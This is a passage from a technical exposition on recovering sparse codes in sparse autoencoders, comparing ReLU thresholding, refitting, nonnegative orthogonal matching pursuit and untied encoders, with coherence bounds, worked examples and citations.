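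With two active atoms, the signed condition is 2·0 + 1·(1/2) < r, or r > 1/2. For a code (x₁, x₂, 0), the pre-activations are

x₁ − x₂/2, x₂ − x₁/2 and −(x₁ + x₂)/2.

The third is always negative. The first two are both positive exactly when the smaller coefficient is more than half the larger. The condition r > 1/2 is therefore also necessary, because no β ≥ 0 finds the support of a code with ratio 1/2 or less. The unsigned condition gives k < ½(1 + 2r), which is at most 1.5, so it does not guarantee support recovery for two active atoms, even when their coefficients are equal.

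The code (1, 0.8, 0) has pre-activations 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9, so any β with 0 ≤ β < 0.3 gives the correct support. At β = 0 the values are 0.6 and 0.3, which makes atom 2's coefficient half of atom 1's, when the true ratio is 0.8. Soft thresholding at β = 0.2 gives 0.4 and 0.1, and the ratio falls to one quarter. At β = 0.3 atom 2 drops out of the support.

### A threshold that is too low or too high

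If the threshold is too low, interference between atoms activates units that should be off. Take the atoms at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and let y be the atom at 0 degrees with coefficient 1. The pre-activations are 1, 0.87, 0.5 and 0. With β = 0, three units are active instead of one, and their combined reconstruction has length 2.18, more than twice that of y.

Raising β just above 0.866 removes the false detections, but the soft version then returns only about 0.13 for the correct atom, while the hard version returns 1. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identifies this as the central difficulty with a ReLU encoder, in which one number sets both the threshold for activating a unit and the amount subtracted from its value.

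Multiplying the outputs by a constant does not correct the shrinkage caused by the bias. Without interference, subtracting β = 0.25 turns coefficients of 1 and 0.5 into 0.75 and 0.25. Their ratio changes from 2:1 to 3:1, and multiplying both by the same constant leaves it at 3:1.

In a trained SAE, a threshold that is too low typically produces many small activations per input, often from atoms that overlap a strongly active one. A unit that is active on many inputs does not by itself indicate that the threshold is too low. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies units that are active on more than 10 per cent of inputs and argues that they are genuine features. Checking whether a unit's activity disappears after refitting is more informative than measuring how often it is active.

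A threshold that is too high shrinks the values and drops weak atoms first. The reconstruction tends to have too small a norm, and the residual y − Dx̂ still has a large positive inner product with some atoms. If such an atom is active, its value may simply be too low. If it is inactive, it may have been missed, but shrinking the value of a similar active atom can have the same effect, so it is best to refit the active values before interpreting the residual.

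Training can also cause shrinkage. Many ReLU SAEs are trained with an ℓ₁ penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that such a penalty rewards smaller coefficients even when the support is known and correct. For one active atom with coefficient x, estimate p and penalty weight λ < x, the loss ½(x − p)² + λp is lowest at p = x − λ, which is the same reduction as from a soft threshold of λ.

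This makes it attractive to train with a light penalty and set the threshold afterwards. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that this sometimes works better than reaching the same sparsity with a heavier ℓ₁ penalty. For ReLU autoencoders, a fixed threshold and TopK performed equally well at test time. For autoencoders trained with TopK, a fixed threshold did as well as TopK when fewer units were active than in training, but worse when more were active.

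Someone who cares more about average error than about the exact support may prefer a different bias. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*, choose it to cancel the average interference at each unit:

b_i = −Σ_{j≠i} (a_iᵀa_j) E[x_j].

They tested it on 5,000 codes with 200 entries, each active with probability 0.02, and a dictionary of 200 low-coherence atoms in 180 dimensions. They tried shifts from −1 to 1, and the error was lowest with no shift. The error rate, which weights active and inactive entries equally, was then 0.21 per cent. For a highly coherent dictionary, it was 45.75 per cent.

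Arpit and colleagues counted an entry as wrong only if it was off by more than 0.1, so small false activations did not affect the score. Their bias produces many such activations, because a unit that should be inactive gives a positive output whenever its interference is above average. If interference is symmetric around its mean, this happens about half the time, so a dictionary of 16,896 atoms would have thousands of active units per input. Where interference is negative on average, as with the 120-degree atoms, the formula gives a positive bias, which is outside the range of thresholds considered here.

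### Refitting the selected atoms

Refitting corrects the distorted values when the support is right. For the code (1, 0.8, 0) in the 120-degree dictionary, thresholding at β = 0.2 selects atoms 1 and 2. Their Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and −1/2 off it, so without noise the refitted coefficients satisfy

x₁ − x₂/2 = 0.6 and −x₁/2 + x₂ = 0.3.

The solution is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8, exactly the true code. The soft and hard versions give the same result, because refitting uses only the support and y.

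Refitting can also give a large gain when there is noise. With five active atoms, coefficients between 0.8 and 1, μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the error bound is about 1.45 for soft thresholding at β = 0.35, the lowest allowed value, and 0.67 for hard thresholding. Refitting on the same support has an error of at most 0.11. For random noise, Ben-Haim and colleagues show that, under the condition above, refitting keeps the squared error below 8(1+α)kσ² log m.

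Papyan and colleagues call this refitting step debiasing and observe that standard convolutional networks have no equivalent. Refitting requires solving a small problem for each input, so a thresholding decoder that uses it is no longer a one-layer encoder. *Corrected Block Sparse Spectral Optimization* (2026) compares decoders using the same number of active atoms for each method and keeps the raw selection separate from the refit. This is useful because a better refit can otherwise look like a better choice of atoms.

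If the selection contains all the correct atoms plus some false ones, and they are all linearly independent, refitting without noise gives the false atoms a coefficient of zero. It is therefore safer to set β slightly too low than too high when a refit follows, provided the extra atoms don't make the code ambiguous. If the selection includes the atoms at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, for instance, least squares can replace the middle one with its neighbours. With noise, nearly parallel atoms cause similar trouble, and Ben-Haim and colleagues warn that a single wrong atom can ruin the whole estimate.

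Refitting cannot restore a missing atom. For y = 2a₁ + a₂ in the 120-degree dictionary, where thresholding misses atom 2, the refit gives atom 1 a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 2 and leaves the residual (0, 0.87). The inner products of the three atoms with this residual are 0, 0.75 and −0.75, so atom 2 is now the only atom with a positive inner product.

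## Nonnegative orthogonal matching pursuit, step by step

For y = 2a₁ + a₂ in the 120-degree dictionary, thresholding missed atom 2, but atom 2 had a positive inner product with the residual left after refitting atom 1. NNOMP uses such residuals to choose each new atom, refitting after every choice. By the time it compares the weak atoms, refitting has removed most of the interference from the strong ones.

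### The algorithm

Let ρ be the residual and S the set of atoms selected so far.

1. Start with x̂ = 0, an empty set S and ρ = y.
2. Compute a_iᵀρ for every atom outside S. If none of these values is positive, stop.
3. Add the atom with the largest value to S.
4. Refit: find the nonnegative weights on S that minimise ‖y − Dx̂‖².
5. Set ρ = y − Dx̂. Stop if S contains k atoms or if ‖ρ‖₂ is below a chosen tolerance. Otherwise return to step 2.

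Step 3 selects the atom that most reduces the squared residual when added on its own. Adding an amount t ≥ 0 of atom i changes the squared residual from ‖ρ‖² to ‖ρ‖² − 2t·a_iᵀρ + t². If a_iᵀρ is positive, the best t is a_iᵀρ, and the squared residual falls by (a_iᵀρ)². Otherwise, the best t is zero. Shen and Mousavi (2020) use the same principle in *Exact Support and Vector Recovery of Constrained Sparse Vectors* to define matching pursuit for many kinds of constraint, including x ≥ 0.

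Stopping after k atoms requires knowing k, and stopping at a tolerance requires a rough estimate of the noise level. Stopping when no atom has a positive inner product with the residual requires neither, but with an SAE dictionary this happens too late to be useful. The atoms in such a dictionary typically surround the origin, which means every y has a nonnegative code that fits it exactly. Any nonzero residual then has a positive inner product with at least one atom, so NNOMP keeps adding atoms until it has fitted the noise as well.

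### Atoms whose weight falls to zero

Ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) selects the atom with the largest absolute inner product and refits by unconstrained least squares, so its weights can be negative. NNOMP requires nonnegative weights in the refit, which can reduce the weight of a previously selected atom to zero.

For example, the atoms a₁ = (1, 0, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1, 0) are orthogonal, and a third atom b = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) overlaps both. The signal y = (1, 1, −0.1) is a₁ + a₂ plus a small error. Its inner product is 1.15 with b and 1 with each of the other atoms, so OMP and NNOMP both select b first and then a₁ and a₂. OMP's last refit gives a₁ and a₂ weights of 1.11 and b a weight of −0.19. NNOMP's last refit sets b to zero and gives a₁ and a₂ their correct weights of 1.

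In the original version of NNOMP, b stays in S after its weight reaches zero and still counts towards k. *An optimized version of non-negative OMP* (Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, 2017) proposes removing such atoms after every refit and calls this version SNNOMP, for support shrinkage. Removing a zero-weight atom doesn't change the error, and every new selection lowers it, so the algorithm never returns to an earlier support and must eventually stop. *Orthogonal greedy algorithms for sparse reconstruction* (Soussen, 2020) includes the removal in NNOMP itself, so it is worth checking which version an implementation uses.

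The difference can be large when atoms are very similar. Nguyen and colleagues tested both versions on a deconvolution problem with 270 atoms in 150 dimensions and a coherence of about 0.99. They let each method select up to 20 more atoms than the true number, then used a statistical criterion to set the size of the final code. With 10 active atoms and no noise, NNOMP found 78 per cent of them and SNNOMP 99 per cent. With 15, the figures were 35 and 96 per cent. But many of the selected atoms were wrong, 53 per cent for NNOMP and 39 per cent for SNNOMP with 10 active atoms. When the signal-to-noise ratio was below 20 decibels, the two versions gave similar results.

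### What it costs

Unconstrained least squares has a closed-form solution that OMP can update cheaply as it adds atoms. Nonnegative least squares has no such formula, which, as Nguyen, Idier and colleagues (2019) explain in *Non-Negative Orthogonal Greedy Algorithms*, makes a fast implementation harder. Their solution is an active-set method, which works as follows:

- Compute the unconstrained least-squares weights on the current atoms, and move from the present weights towards them.
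- If a weight reaches zero on the way, stop there, set that atom aside and compute new target weights.
- On reaching the target, check whether any atom set aside now has a positive inner product with the residual. If so, bring it back and continue. If not, the refit is complete.

Each refit starts from the previous weights, with the new atom at zero. This warm start helps because little usually changes between refits. In the 2017 deconvolution tests, no refit needed more than two rounds. An older implementation called a standard MATLAB routine that started every refit from scratch, which made it very slow for large supports.

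In *Fast Non-Negative Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, Yaghoobi, Wu and Davies (2015) proposed a faster variant of NNOMP. It combines selection and refitting in one recursive update and never solves the constrained problem exactly, so its output can differ from NNOMP's. In the noiseless deconvolution tests, it took 5 milliseconds for 10 active atoms, compared with 9 for NNOMP and 18 for SNNOMP. But on average 41 per cent of its coefficients were negative, so it would be a poor choice for a highly coherent dictionary.

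With warm starts, the sign constraint adds little computation to OMP. Soussen reports that on a 1200 × 1140 dictionary, NNOMP required 1.1 times as much computation as OMP at both 60 and 80 selected atoms.

Nonnegative orthogonal matching pursuit takes more computation than a one-layer encoder mainly because it has to search for each new atom. For a dictionary the size of the GPT-2 SAE, computing Dᵀρ takes about 13 million multiplications, the same as the encoder's single matrix product, and a code with 36 atoms needs 36 searches. Storing the Gram matrix DᵀD avoids most of this work, because Dᵀρ = Dᵀy − DᵀDx̂ and x̂ has few nonzero entries. The 36 searches together then take less than twice the encoder's multiplications. However, the Gram matrix has 285 million entries, and the algorithm still has to select atoms one at a time.

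### The coherence guarantee

Without noise, NNOMP finds the support of every nonnegative code with k active atoms in k steps if

μ < 1/(2k−1),

which is the limit k < ½(1 + 1/μ) from the earlier sections, with no dependence on the amplitude ratio.

Bruckstein and colleagues stated the result in 2008 without a proof. A later analysis by Kim and colleagues required a condition that can hold only for k = 1 or 2, and *K-step analysis of orthogonal greedy algorithms for non-negative sparse representations* then proved the result. The usual proof for OMP is not enough for NNOMP because it shows only that some active atom has a larger absolute inner product with the residual than any inactive atom. If that inner product is negative, NNOMP cannot select the atom.

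The 2021 proof avoids this problem by using a property of OMP called sign preservation. If y comes from a nonnegative code and μ < 1/(2k−1), all of OMP's weights are positive after each of the k steps. An atom selected for a negative inner product would get a negative weight in the refit that follows, so OMP must select only atoms with positive inner products, and NNOMP makes the same selections. Since the unconstrained weights are already positive, NNOMP's refit returns them unchanged. The two methods therefore coincide, so NNOMP finds the support in k steps, as earlier work had shown for OMP. Individual weights can still rise and fall between steps before reaching their final values, as an example from Soussen shows.

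The sign constraint therefore brings no benefit where this guarantee applies. *K-step analysis of orthogonal greedy algorithms for non-negative sparse representations* makes the same point, and recommends nonnegative versions for coherent dictionaries and noisy data, where they do better in practice.

There is also a shorter route to the support result, without sign preservation, which makes it clear why the amplitude ratio drops out. Suppose that NNOMP has selected only active atoms so far and that s of them have positive weight. Let R be the set of the other k − s active atoms. By a lemma of Shen and Mousavi, the residual is

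ρ = Σ_{j∈R} x_j ã_j,

where ã_j is what remains of a_j after subtracting its projection onto the span of the s fitted atoms. The x_j are the true coefficients, all positive. The coefficients of the fitted atoms no longer appear, however large they were.

Let x_R be the largest coefficient in R. Bounding the inner products of the projected atoms in terms of μ gives, for the atom with that coefficient,

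a_iᵀρ ≥ c(1 − (k−1)μ)x_R,

and for any inactive atom,

a_iᵀρ ≤ c(k−s)μx_R,

with the same factor c = (1+μ)/(1 − (s−1)μ) in both. The first bound is larger than the second when (2k−1−s)μ < 1, which holds at every step if μ < 1/(2k−1). A selected atom whose weight has fallen to zero cannot have a positive inner product with ρ after a refit, so the next selection is always a new active atom. After k steps NNOMP has all of them, and the refit returns the exact code.

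NNOMP only requires the strongest active atom not yet selected to stand out against interference from atoms that are no stronger, whereas thresholding requires the weakest active atom to stand out against interference from the strongest.

Unequal coefficients can even help. If each coefficient is at most half the next larger one, the other coefficients in R add up to less than x_R, and the same argument works for every k < 1/μ − 1. At μ = 0.05 this covers up to 18 active atoms, compared with 10 for arbitrary coefficients. The thresholding guarantee covers only two for coefficients like these. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS* (2014) reviews related results for ordinary OMP on codes whose coefficients decay fast enough.

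### Noise and sharpness

Noise with ‖e‖₂ ≤ ε moves each of these inner products by at most ε. The argument still works if

x_min > 2ε / (1 − (2k−1)μ).

Stopping when ‖ρ‖₂ ≤ ε then gives the right number of atoms, because ‖ρ‖₂ is greater than ε while any active atom is missing and at most ‖e‖₂ once all of them are present. In *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Sparse Signal Recovery*, Cai and Wang prove results of this kind for OMP, with explicit stopping rules and conditions on the coherence and the smallest coefficient. *Sign preservation analysis of orthogonal greedy algorithms* extends the sign result, and therefore the guarantee for NNOMP, to noisy data.

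With five active atoms, μ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and a largest coefficient of 10, the earlier guarantee for thresholding requires every coefficient to exceed 4.7. The guarantee for NNOMP requires them to exceed 0.37, regardless of the largest coefficient.

No higher limit on μ holds for all dictionaries. A counterexample starts with 2k unit vectors whose pairwise inner products all equal −1/(2k−1), so that the vectors sum to zero. Negating the last k of them gives a dictionary with coherence exactly 1/(2k−1), in which the sum of the first k atoms equals the sum of the last k. This sum has two nonnegative codes with k atoms each, so no decoder can recover both.

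### Four atoms that defeat a tied encoder

A small example within the guarantee shows how NNOMP succeeds where tied weights fail. Write g_ij for a_iᵀa_j, and let four atoms have the overlaps

g₁₂ = g₂₃ = −0.05, g₁₃ = 0, g₁₄ = g₂₄ = g₃₄ = 0.05.

Let x = (10, 1, 1, 0) with no noise. With tied weights, the pre-activations are 9.95, 0.45, 0.95 and 0.60. Atom 4 is inactive but has a higher pre-activation than atom 2, which is active, because atom 1 lowers unit 2 by 0.5 and raises unit 4 by 0.5. Each shift is half the size of atom 2's coefficient. No single threshold for all units gives the right support, and keeping the three largest values selects atoms 1, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3.

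Giving each unit its own bias does not help either. For the code (0, 0, 0, 10), unit 2 should be off, but its pre-activation is 0.50. The unit would have to switch on at 0.45 and stay off at 0.50, which no bias can achieve with tied weights.

The coherence is only 0.05, so the NNOMP guarantee covers up to 10 active atoms. The inner products with the residual develop as follows:

| Atoms selected | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 | Atom 4 |
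|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9475 | 0.95 | 0.1025 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 0.995 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting atom 1's contribution raises atom 2's correlation with the residual from 0.45 to almost 0.95 and lowers atom 4's from 0.60 to about 0.10. NNOMP selects atoms 1, 3 and 2 in that order, and the last refit gives the coefficients (10, 1, 1, 0) exactly.

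Applying a threshold below 0.45 and then refitting would also recover this code, because the four atoms are linearly independent. But in a dictionary of thousands of atoms, a threshold that low might select more atoms than there are dimensions, in which case the refit would not have a unique solution.

### Beyond the coherence guarantee

The 120-degree atoms have μ = 1/2, so the coherence guarantee covers only codes with one active atom. NNOMP nevertheless recovers every nonnegative code with at most two active atoms. For a code (x₁, x₂, 0) with x₁ ≥ x₂ > 0, the pre-activations given earlier show that atom 1's is positive and at least as large as atom 2's, while atom 3's is negative. NNOMP therefore selects atom 1 first (or possibly atom 2 if x₁ = x₂, which works equally well). After the refit on atom 1, the inner products with the residual are 0, 3x₂/4 and −3x₂/4, so NNOMP selects atom 2,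 and the next refit gives the exact code. The same holds for the other pairs by symmetry, and a code with one active atom takes a single step.

OMP, by contrast, fails for y = a₁ + a₂. Because y = −a₃, atom 3 has the largest absolute inner product with y, and OMP returns that atom with weight −1. Even if OMP started with atom 1, the other two atoms would then have equal absolute inner products, and only the sign would show which is correct.

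Shen and Mousavi give exact conditions for supports this small. For active atoms 1 and 2 with |g₁₂| < 1, their conditions for NNOMP to recover every code on that support reduce to three inequalities for each other atom j:

g_j1 + g_j2 < 1 + g₁₂,

g_j2 − g₁₂g_j1 < 1 − g₁₂²,

g_j1 − g₁₂g_j2 < 1 − g₁₂².

The first inequality ensures that the first selection is correct. Shen and Mousavi state it for all positive coefficients x₁ and x₂, and the form above is the hardest case, where the coefficients are equal. The other two inequalities ensure that the second selection is correct, one for each active atom that could have been selected first. For the 120-degree atoms, the left-hand sides are −1, −3/4 and −3/4 and the right-hand sides are 1/2, 3/4 and 3/4, so all three hold easily.

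For OMP and codes of either sign, a single stricter inequality replaces the second and third, requiring the absolute values of their left-hand sides to sum to less than 1 − g₁₂². In the 120-degree dictionary that sum is 3/2, twice the limit. The inequality fails because of negative overlaps, which are harmless for NNOMP.

With three active atoms, the exact conditions again follow the steps of the algorithm. The active atoms must be linearly independent, and the first selection must be correct for all positive coefficients. The second must be correct after any of the three possible first selections. The third must be correct only after pairs that NNOMP can reach. Shen and Mousavi show that at least two of the three pairs are always reachable, but the remaining pair may be unreachable for every positive code.

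For larger supports they give a sufficient condition instead. It requires that, after any subset of the active atoms has been fitted, the best remaining active atom scores higher than every inactive one for all positive values of the remaining coefficients. Each subset can be checked with linear inequalities, but a support of 36 atoms has about 69 billion subsets, and a dictionary has vastly more supports than that, so the test is practical only for small supports of special interest.

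Shen and Mousavi also show that a well-known sufficient condition for OMP, due to Tropp, is not necessary, although textbooks present it as such. The condition guarantees that OMP recovers all codes on a support S if ‖D_S⁺a_j‖₁ < 1 for every inactive atom j, where D_S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the active atoms' matrix. Shen and Mousavi found four atoms for which the left-hand side is exactly 1 and OMP still recovers every code that uses all three atoms of S. They also prove that such exceptions have probability zero among random dictionaries, so the condition is still a good guide for OMP in practice.

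### When an early selection is wrong

NNOMP can select an inactive atom first if that atom overlaps several active atoms. In the earlier example with b = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), the overlaps of b with a₁ and a₂ add up to 1.2, but the first inequality requires a sum below 1. Without noise, the inner product of b with x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ is 0.6(x₁ + x₂). When x₁ is the larger coefficient, this exceeds x₁, the inner product with a₁, if x₂ is more than two-thirds of x₁. So NNOMP selects b first when the coefficients are nearly equal, whereas thresholding works worst when they are very unequal.

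For y = a₁ + a₂, NNOMP mistakenly selects b first, with a weight of 1.2. That weight falls to 0.94 when NNOMP adds a₁ and to zero when it adds a₂. If NNOMP stops after two atoms because k = 2, the residual still has 47 per cent of the length of y, whereas a third step reduces it to zero.

It therefore helps to run NNOMP a few steps beyond the expected k and watch for weights that drop sharply as new atoms are added. Noise may leave a false atom with a small positive weight instead of zero, so one can remove the atoms with the smallest weights, refit, and check that the residual has hardly grown.

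NNOMP can select the wrong atoms and still reconstruct y exactly. For y = (1, 1) and atoms at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, the atoms at 30 and 60 degrees tie for first place. If NNOMP takes the one at 30 degrees, it selects the atom at 90 degrees next, because that atom has the largest inner product with the residual. The refit gives them weights of 1.15 and 0.42 and reconstructs y exactly. This is a third two-atom code for y, in addition to the two found when this dictionary first appeared. The residual is zero and no weight has collapsed toward zero, so nothing in the result indicates that another code may have produced y.

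Extra steps or favourable coefficients may not be enough to avoid a wrong selection. *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares* (Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues, 2011) proves that for some dictionaries there are supports that OMP never recovers in k steps, whatever the coefficients. This does not happen with orthogonal least squares, which tries each candidate atom and selects the one that leaves the smallest error after refitting. Its nonnegative version needs more computation relative to its unconstrained counterpart than NNOMP does. In Soussen's measurements, the ratio of nonnegative to unconstrained computation was 2.1 at 60 atoms and 4.1 at 80.

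### Repeating a ReLU layer

A decoder can also threshold several times, a middle ground between one thresholding step and k sequential selections. Each pass computes the residual, corrects all the coefficients at once and applies ReLU again. Unlike NNOMP, this method can drop an atom in one pass and bring it back in the next.

Bian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Newton-Direction-Based ReLU-Thresholding Methods for Nonnegative Sparse Signal Recovery*, propose the update

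x̂ ← H_k(ReLU(x̂ + λ(DᵀD + ηI)⁻¹Dᵀ(y − Dx̂))),

where H_k keeps the k largest entries, λ is a step size and η > 0 makes the matrix invertible. The inverse matrix takes account of the overlaps that a plain thresholding step ignores. A second version refits by nonnegative least squares on the selected atoms after every pass.

When all nonzero singular values of D are equal, the correction simplifies to Dᵀ(y − Dx̂) for a suitable λ. With this correction and k = 3, the first pass on the four-atom example gives (9.95, 0, 0.95, 0.60), which has the wrong support. The second pass gives (9.92, 0.965, 0.92, 0.055) before H_k is applied. Its three largest entries are the correct ones, so a refit returns the exact code.

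The main theorem uses the restricted isometry constant δ_3k, the smallest δ for which ‖Dv‖² lies between (1−δ)‖v‖² and (1+δ)‖v‖² for every v with at most 3k nonzero entries. Let σ₁ and σ_d be the largest and smallest singular values of D. If

δ_3k + σ₁² − σ_d² < 0.618

and λ lies in a range that depends on η, σ₁ and σ_d, then after p passes the error is at most

α^p‖x̂⁽⁰⁾ − x‖₂ + C‖e‖₂,

where x̂⁽⁰⁾ is the starting code, α < 1 and C is a constant. Without noise, the error therefore shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each pass. The version with refitting has a similar guarantee with 0.577 in place of 0.618. Neither condition involves the amplitude ratio, and η can be as small as one likes, whereas an earlier method of this type needed η > σ₁².

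The condition on the singular values is very hard to meet with an overcomplete dictionary. For 16,896 random unit-length atoms in 768 dimensions, σ₁² is about 32 and σ_d² about 14, a difference of roughly 19. Bian and colleagues tested their methods on random Gaussian matrices with more columns than rows, for which the difference is typically above 4. They report that the version with refitting is competitive with existing methods, but their theorem does not explain its success on such matrices.

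Multiplying y and D by √(m/d)·(DDᵀ)^(−1/2) makes the singular values equal and removes the difference, but δ_3k must then be small for the transformed dictionary. Even for a dictionary of this size that met the Welch bound, where the singular values are already equal, the coherence bound δ_3k ≤ (3k−1)μ would guarantee recovery for only up to six active atoms, compared with 14 for NNOMP.

Once the dictionary is fixed, each pass takes about as much computation as one encoder layer, plus a small amount for the reconstruction Dx̂. This is because the matrix (DᵀD + ηI)⁻¹Dᵀ equals Dᵀ(DDᵀ + ηI)⁻¹, so it requires only one d × d inverse, computed in advance. The number of passes depends on the accuracy required and on α, while NNOMP always needs at least one step per active atom. Refitting adds a nonnegative least-squares problem to every pass, and both versions need k as an input.

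Starting from x̂ = 0, the first pass computes H_k(ReLU(Wy)) with W = λ(DᵀD + ηI)⁻¹Dᵀ. This is a one-layer ReLU encoder with zero bias, followed by TopK, and its weights are generally not tied to the dictionary. As η approaches zero, the rows of W approach the directions of (DDᵀ)⁻¹a_i, which minimise the squared interference at each unit.

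## Whether training the encoder's weights and biases can close the gap

With free weights, interference comes from the entries w_iᵀa_j of WD, not from the overlaps between atoms. Two nearly parallel atoms can therefore have little interference if each atom's row of W is nearly orthogonal to the other atom.

Untying the weights solves the earlier four-atom example, where tied weights failed for every choice of biases. Those atoms are linearly independent, so W = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ makes WD the identity. The pre-activations change from 9.95, 0.45, 0.95 and 0.60 to 10, 1, 1 and 0, and with zero bias the encoder recovers every nonnegative code on those atoms exactly. But linear independence requires m ≤ d, and the dictionaries of interest have m > d.

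### Choosing the rows

In 2008, Schnass and Vandergheynst, in *Dictionary Preconditioning for Greedy Algorithms*, proposed selecting atoms with a second matrix, a sensing dictionary, while keeping D for the reconstruction. The columns of the sensing dictionary are the rows w_i. Scale them so that w_iᵀa_i = 1, and let μ̃₁(k) be the largest total of |w_iᵀa_j| for one row and k other atoms. Their condition for one-step selection to find the support is

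μ̃₁(k) + μ̃₁(k−1) < r.

With W = Dᵀ, μ̃₁ is the ordinary cumulative coherence.

The best W is hard to compute, so the method alternates between two easy steps. Starting from DᵀD, it sets the diagonal to 1 and clips every off-diagonal entry to the Welch bound, then finds the nearest matrix of the form WD. For 256 random atoms in 128 dimensions, this raised the number of active atoms that thresholding is guaranteed to recover from two to four when all coefficients have the same size. It also raised the share of random supports that thresholding recovered. For a dictionary made of two orthonormal bases, however, recovery did not improve, because reducing the largest overlaps increased many small ones.

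A worst-case design also ignores how often each atom is active. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) constructs a sensing dictionary for good average performance when the distribution of supports is known.

Matching pursuit can use a sensing dictionary too, but it can then select the same atom again, because the residual after a refit is orthogonal to the selected atoms but not to their sensing rows. Schnass and Vandergheynst therefore cannot guarantee that it finds k atoms in k steps.

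Free weights help most when the atoms share a common direction. Suppose every atom is (c_i + 3u)/√10, where the unit vectors c_i have small overlaps and the unit vector u is orthogonal to all of them. Any two atoms then have an inner product of about 0.9, so an encoder with tied weights has trouble telling them apart even when only one is active. The row w_i = √10·c_i removes u and leaves only the overlaps between the c_i. However, this row is about 3.2 times as long as the atom, so it can amplify noise by the same factor. Removing u from y and from the atoms before decoding can help NNOMP in the same way.

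*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses a construction of this kind to show that interference can stay small even when atoms are nearly parallel to one another and rows are nearly parallel to one another. Each row can also be almost orthogonal to its own atom, provided the row is long. A row of length L that gives a response of 1 to its own unit-length atom has a cosine of 1/L with it, so a row of length 1 must equal the atom. An SAE's encoder and decoder directions can therefore differ without either being wrong.

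### Exact values are impossible when m > d

Suppose that an encoder returns the exact code whenever two atoms are active, with coefficients anywhere between x_min and x_max, where x_min < x_max. If atoms i and j are active, unit i must output the positive number x_i. ReLU does not change positive numbers, so

(w_iᵀa_i)x_i + (w_iᵀa_j)x_j + b_i = x_i.

This must hold as each coefficient varies separately. Varying x_i gives w_iᵀa_i = 1, and varying x_j gives w_iᵀa_j = 0, which leaves b_i = 0. The same argument applies to every pair, so WD is the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But WD has rank at most d, so no such encoder exists when m > d.

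The proof uses only the values of active units, so it also covers JumpReLU and TopK. No function applied to each unit separately can close the gap. If w_iᵀa_j were nonzero for some j ≠ i, changing x_i and adjusting x_j could leave the pre-activation the same, and unit i would have to give two different outputs for the same input. WD would therefore have to be diagonal, with nonzero diagonal entries because each unit must respond to its own atom, so its rank would again be m.

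This argument requires the coefficients to vary. If exactly two of the 120-degree atoms are always active, each with coefficient 1, an encoder with W = 2Dᵀ and zero bias recovers every code exactly.

O'Neill and colleagues prove a closely related result, which they call the SAE amortisation gap. In Theorem 3.1, they show that an encoder with one linear map and one nonlinearity must have a nonzero amortisation gap when the codes have at most K nonzero entries, where K ≥ 2, and are projected into fewer dimensions in a way that still allows sparse recovery.

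The proof starts with codes that have one active atom. To recover such a code, the pre-activation must have the right value at the active unit and be zero or negative at every other unit. When two such codes are added, their pre-activations also add by linearity, so the active values stay correct only if the interference between the two units is exactly zero. Repeating this for every pair makes the matrix of pre-activations diagonal, which contradicts its limited rank. The proof omits biases, although the paper says that the result extends to them. The argument with varying coefficients confirms this for nonnegative codes.

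The theorem does not say how large the gap is. A lower bound follows from the Welch bound for WD. Let ω be the value of that bound, and suppose k atoms are active, including atom i. If unit i is on, its error is

(w_iᵀa_i − 1)x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_iᵀa_j)x_j + b_i.

As the coefficients vary between x_min and x_max, this expression can change by up to (x_max − x_min) times the sum of the absolute values of its multipliers. The largest error is at least half that maximum change.

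Schnass and Vandergheynst prove a lemma that bounds such sums. If n nonnegative numbers have squares that add up to c, the K largest add up to at least K√(c/n) whenever K² ≤ n. Applied to the rows of WD, the lemma shows that some unit must either miss an active atom or have an error as large as

½(x_max − x_min)·min(1, (k−1)ω),

provided (k−1)² ≤ m−1.

For a dictionary the size of the GPT-2 SAE, ω is about 0.035. With coefficients between 0.5 and 1 and two active atoms, the bound is about 0.009, which would rarely matter. With 30 or more active atoms, it rises to 0.25. In the worst case, that unit estimates its coefficient no better than an encoder that always returns 0.75.

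An encoder can find the correct support even when its values are wrong, and refitting can then correct the values, as it did for the 120-degree atoms. O'Neill and colleagues describe SAE encoders as inherently insufficient for accurate sparse inference, but their theorem proves this only for recovering exact values. Klindt and colleagues suggest that suboptimal inference may help explain why different SAEs learn different features. That may be true, but a nonzero gap of unknown size is weak evidence for it.

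### A test for the support

To recover the support, unit i only has to be positive when atom i is active and zero otherwise. Its output is positive on one side of a hyperplane and zero on the other, so it can be correct for every code in a class only if some hyperplane separates the activations with atom i active from those without it.

No weights and bias can separate the two sets if their convex hulls meet, where a set's convex hull contains all weighted averages of its points. At a point in both hulls, w_iᵀy + b_i would have to be positive, as a weighted average of positive values, and also zero or negative, as a weighted average of values that are zero or negative. If the coefficients lie between fixed positive limits, disjoint hulls also guarantee that suitable weights and a bias exist. Each unit has its own row and bias, so an encoder can then find every support in the class if and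 only if the two hulls are disjoint for every unit.

In code space, the hyperplane x_i = x_min/2 separates codes with atom i active from codes without it. Multiplying by D can destroy this separation when m > d, because it maps the codes into fewer dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example of a concept whose boundary is flat in code space but curved in activation space, where a linear probe cannot match it.

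The test becomes a calculation for codes with at most k active atoms and nonzero coefficients between x_min and x_max, including the case y = 0. Scale the row w so that wᵀa_i = 1. Let P(w) and N(w) be the earlier sums P_i and N_i with the row's responses in place of the overlaps: the k largest positive ones, and the total size of the k − 1 most negative ones. Without noise, unit i can be correct for every code exactly when some row satisfies

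P(w) + N(w) < r.
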